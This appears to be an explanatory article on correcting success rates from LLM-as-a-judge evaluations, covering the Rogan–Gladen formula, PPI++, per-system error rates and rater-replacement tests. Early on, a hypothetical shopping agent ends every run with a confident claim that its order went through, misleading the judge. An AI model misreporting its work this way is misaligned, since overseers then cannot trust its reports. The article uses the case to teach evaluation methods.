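judged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

**true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

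Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

Suppose a judge passes 60% of an agent's attempts to buy socks, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The true rate is

(0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 57.1%

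The judge also passes 60% of a second agent's attempts. This agent ends every run with a confident report that the order went through, and the judge believes it more often than it should, so specificity falls to 0.65. The true rate is now

(0.60 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.65 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.55 ≈ 45.5%

The two agents have the same score, although one is almost 12 points better than the other.

| Per 1,000 runs | First agent | Second agent |
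|---|---|---|
| True successes | 571 | 455 |
| True successes that the judge passes | 514 | 409 |
| True failures | 429 | 545 |
| True failures that the judge passes | 86 | 191 |
| All passes | 600 | 600 |

The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called **Youden's J**. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes successes and failures equally often has a J of 0, and no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts. A low J also magnifies any error in the other figures. If the judged rate is off by one percentage point, the corrected rate is off by about 1.4 points when J is 0.7 and by five points when J is 0.2.

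### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The formula treats sensitivity and specificity as known, but the team has estimated them from a small sample. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the corrected rate. With *a* as sensitivity, *b* as specificity, *p* as the judged rate and *t* as the corrected rate, the variance is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *t*² *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

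Here *n* is the number of runs that only the judge has marked, *m*₀ is the number of labeled failures, and *m*₁ is the number of labeled successes. The 95% range is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues make further adjustments for small samples.

Suppose the judge marked 1,000 of the first agent's runs, and people labeled another 100 successes and 100 failures. The corrected rate is 57.1%, plus or minus 8.1 points. If the judge marked 10,000 runs instead, the margin would shrink only to 6.9 points, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty would come from the small human-labeled sample.

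The comparison with the second agent is even less certain. With 200 human labels for each agent, the difference is 11.7 points, give or take 14.3, so the agents could be equally good. Excluding zero from that range would take about 400 labels for each agent.

Ignoring this uncertainty makes the results look more precise than they are. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, using 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels. Ranges around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, while their corrected ranges contained it about 95% of the time.

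The correction can also change a study's main finding. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the best agent, Claude 4.5 Opus, had a success rate of 48.8%, and they emphasize that no model reached 50%. Their judge had a sensitivity of 32/44 and a specificity of 54/56. If these rates hold for Opus, its corrected success rate is about 65%, with a range of roughly 50% to 81%. Ma and colleagues do warn that their success rates are lower bounds.

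### When human labels alone are better

A team that has 200 human labels might not need the judge's verdicts. If people label 200 randomly chosen runs from the first agent, the share they pass is accurate to within about 6.9 points, compared with 8.1 points for the correction with 1,000 judged runs.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%, even with unlimited judged runs. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark, so whether a judge is good enough depends on the task as well as the judge.

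### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

**Prediction-powered inference**, a method from 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to improve them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

judge's average on the unlabeled runs + (people's average − judge's average on the labeled runs)

Suppose the judge passes 60% of 1,000 unlabeled runs. On 200 labeled runs, people pass 55% and the judge passes 58%. The judge's pass rate is three points too high on the labeled runs, so the corrected estimate for the unlabeled runs is 60 − 3 = 57%.

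A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

people's average + *λ* × (judge's average on the unlabeled runs − judge's average on the labeled runs)

The method chooses *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible. With *λ* = 0.6, the example gives 55 + 0.6 × (60 − 58) = 56.2%. If the judge is useless, *λ* falls toward 0 and the estimate approaches the team's human average. The Rogan–Gladen estimate, by contrast, becomes very unstable when J is low.

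The table compares the methods for the first agent, with 1,000 judged runs and 200 human labels. The figures come from the formulas above, using the best value of *λ*.

| Method | 95% range, in points |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | ± 3.0, but around the wrong rate |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ± 8.1 |
| Human labels alone | ± 6.9 |
| PPI++ | ± 5.2 |

The team would have to label about 340 runs to reach ± 5.2 points with people alone. The judge therefore saves about 140 human labels in this example, which is useful, but people still have to label about 200 runs.

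Prediction-powered inference requires labeled runs that resemble the rest, and Lee and colleagues show that it is biased when the two groups have different success rates. If 75% of the labeled runs succeed but only 50% of the new ones do, the simple version overestimates the new rate by 7.5 points for a judge with a J of 0.7. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives the right answer on average if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so it is the better choice for old labels when only the website's success rate has changed. A team that can label a fresh random sample will usually do better with PPI++.

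### Why each system needs its own error rates

Labeling runs from only one system and applying the judge's error rates on those runs to every system saves work, but it can make a comparison worse. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark whose answer key gives each model's true accuracy. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows each method's estimates, based on verdicts from the judge Mistral Large.

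| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected judge picked the wrong winner. Correcting it with shared error rates made the mistake much larger, yet the result still looked certain. This happened because the judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers (J = 0.38) than Gemma's (J = 0.09). Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but left a range too wide to use. PPI++ picked the right winner with half as many labels, although it exaggerated the lead.

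Similar error rates don't guarantee a reliable comparison either. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a range that excluded zero. PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with a range that included the true difference.

Fiedler recommends measuring J for every system, along with the uncertainty in the difference between systems. If J is low or differs clearly between them, the report's author should make a weaker claim and shouldn't pick whichever method gives the most attractive result.

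### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

Many judgments have no true rate to recover, because people's opinions define the right answer. A team may then want to know whether it can use a model in place of another rater. The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues answers this with at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater, say Ana.
2. For each item, compare how closely Ana and the model each match the remaining raters.
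3. Calculate how often the model matches them at least as well as Ana does, and how often Ana matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from Ana's figure, because a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than Ana's reduced figure.
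6. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the model does at least as well as Ana on 82 of 100 items, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 88. If Ana is an expert, an allowance of 0.20 lowers her score from 0.88 to 0.68, and the model's 0.82 is significantly higher. If she is a trained rater, the allowance is 0.15, which lowers her score to 0.73, and the model's lead is slightly too small to be significant. Because the allowance can change the outcome, the team should choose it before seeing the results.

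The test can separate models that look alike on ordinary measures. Six trained raters scored features of skin lesions in images, and the scores of four models from 2024 all correlated with theirs at about 0.7. On the test, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six raters, GPT-4o mini beat four and GPT-4o beat none. All four models passed on features related to color but struggled with shape, such as irregular borders. A model that can replace a rater on one criterion may fail on another, so a shop should test "looks attractive" and "is easy to use" separately.

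The test needs the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. Of the 20 datasets in the study by Omar and colleagues, 11 don't meet this condition. Their version repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares the agreement of the two panels. The allowed loss depends on how much people disagree:

allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

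For the caption ratings, where human agreement was 0.87, the allowed loss was 0.013. The best model lowered agreement by about 0.02, so it failed. The same loss would have passed on a task with a human agreement of 0.5, where the limit would be 0.05.

About 100 items are often enough for this test too, although yes-or-no questions need more. Omar and colleagues checked the test's results on a set of small photographs with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

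Neither version corrects a success rate, and neither can detect a bias that the model shares with the raters. For example, a panel of designers who all like sparse pages could approve a model with the same taste.

### When raters have good reasons to disagree

Some disagreements between labelers come from mistakes, such as one person missing a screenshot that shows the order failed. The two can settle these by looking at the screenshots together after labeling separately. Other disagreements come from an unclear rule about, for example, whether a purchase counts if the agent chose a slower delivery. The team can settle these by deciding what it wants to measure.

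The correction formulas need a single answer for every run. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for resolving disputes. If people can't agree on, for example, 8 of 100 runs, the team can calculate the result twice, once with all eight as successes and once with all eight as failures. If both results lead to the same decision, the dispute doesn't affect it.

When people disagree about taste, forcing a consensus would hide the spread of opinions. The usual tests of whether a model can replace a human rater don't require it to reproduce that spread. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when raters choose between categories, a judge that always gives the majority answer gets the best possible score on their test. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different views and found that a model following the larger group usually passed.

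They suggest two alternatives. A team that knows which group each rater belongs to can run the test within each group, with at least three ratings per item from each group. The sock shop could do this for new and returning customers. A team that doesn't know the groups can use a stricter version of the test, which also fails a model that makes the panel agree too much, because such a model hides real differences between people.

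Very low agreement among raters is a problem for any of these tests. In Calderon and colleagues' version, the model usually fails, because nobody can tell whether it or the left-out rater matches the other raters better. In Omar and colleagues' version, the allowed loss grows, so even random answers can pass. The team first needs clearer instructions or a question that people can answer more consistently.

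### Which checks each use needs

Readers of a published success rate need the raw and corrected rates, the number of human labels, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and a range that includes the uncertainty from the human sample. For a comparison, Fiedler also asks for the error rates of each system and whether the correction used shared or separate labels. A team that only wants to decide which drafts to look at first needs much less supporting detail.

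| Use | Human labels | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking drafts that people will review anyway | A small spot check | Show each pair in both orders; look at some low-ranked drafts |
| Finding broken pages | At least 30 known failures | False positive rate; a random sample of the runs that the judge passed |
| Tracking one product over time | A labeled set, with new labels after major changes | Keep the same judge and prompt; run any new judge on the old labels first |
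| Replacing one of several raters | At least three raters, about 100 items | Human agreement of at least 0.2; a replacement test for each criterion |
| Predicting opinions that differ between customers | At least three ratings per item from each group | Separate results for each group; the spread of answers as well as the majority |
| Choosing between two agents or designs | A random sample from each, often several hundred runs | Separate error rates; a range around the difference |
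| Publishing a success rate | A random sample with at least two independent labels per run | The numbers of correct passes, wrong passes, correct failures and wrong failures; a corrected rate with its range; a new check whenever the judge changes |
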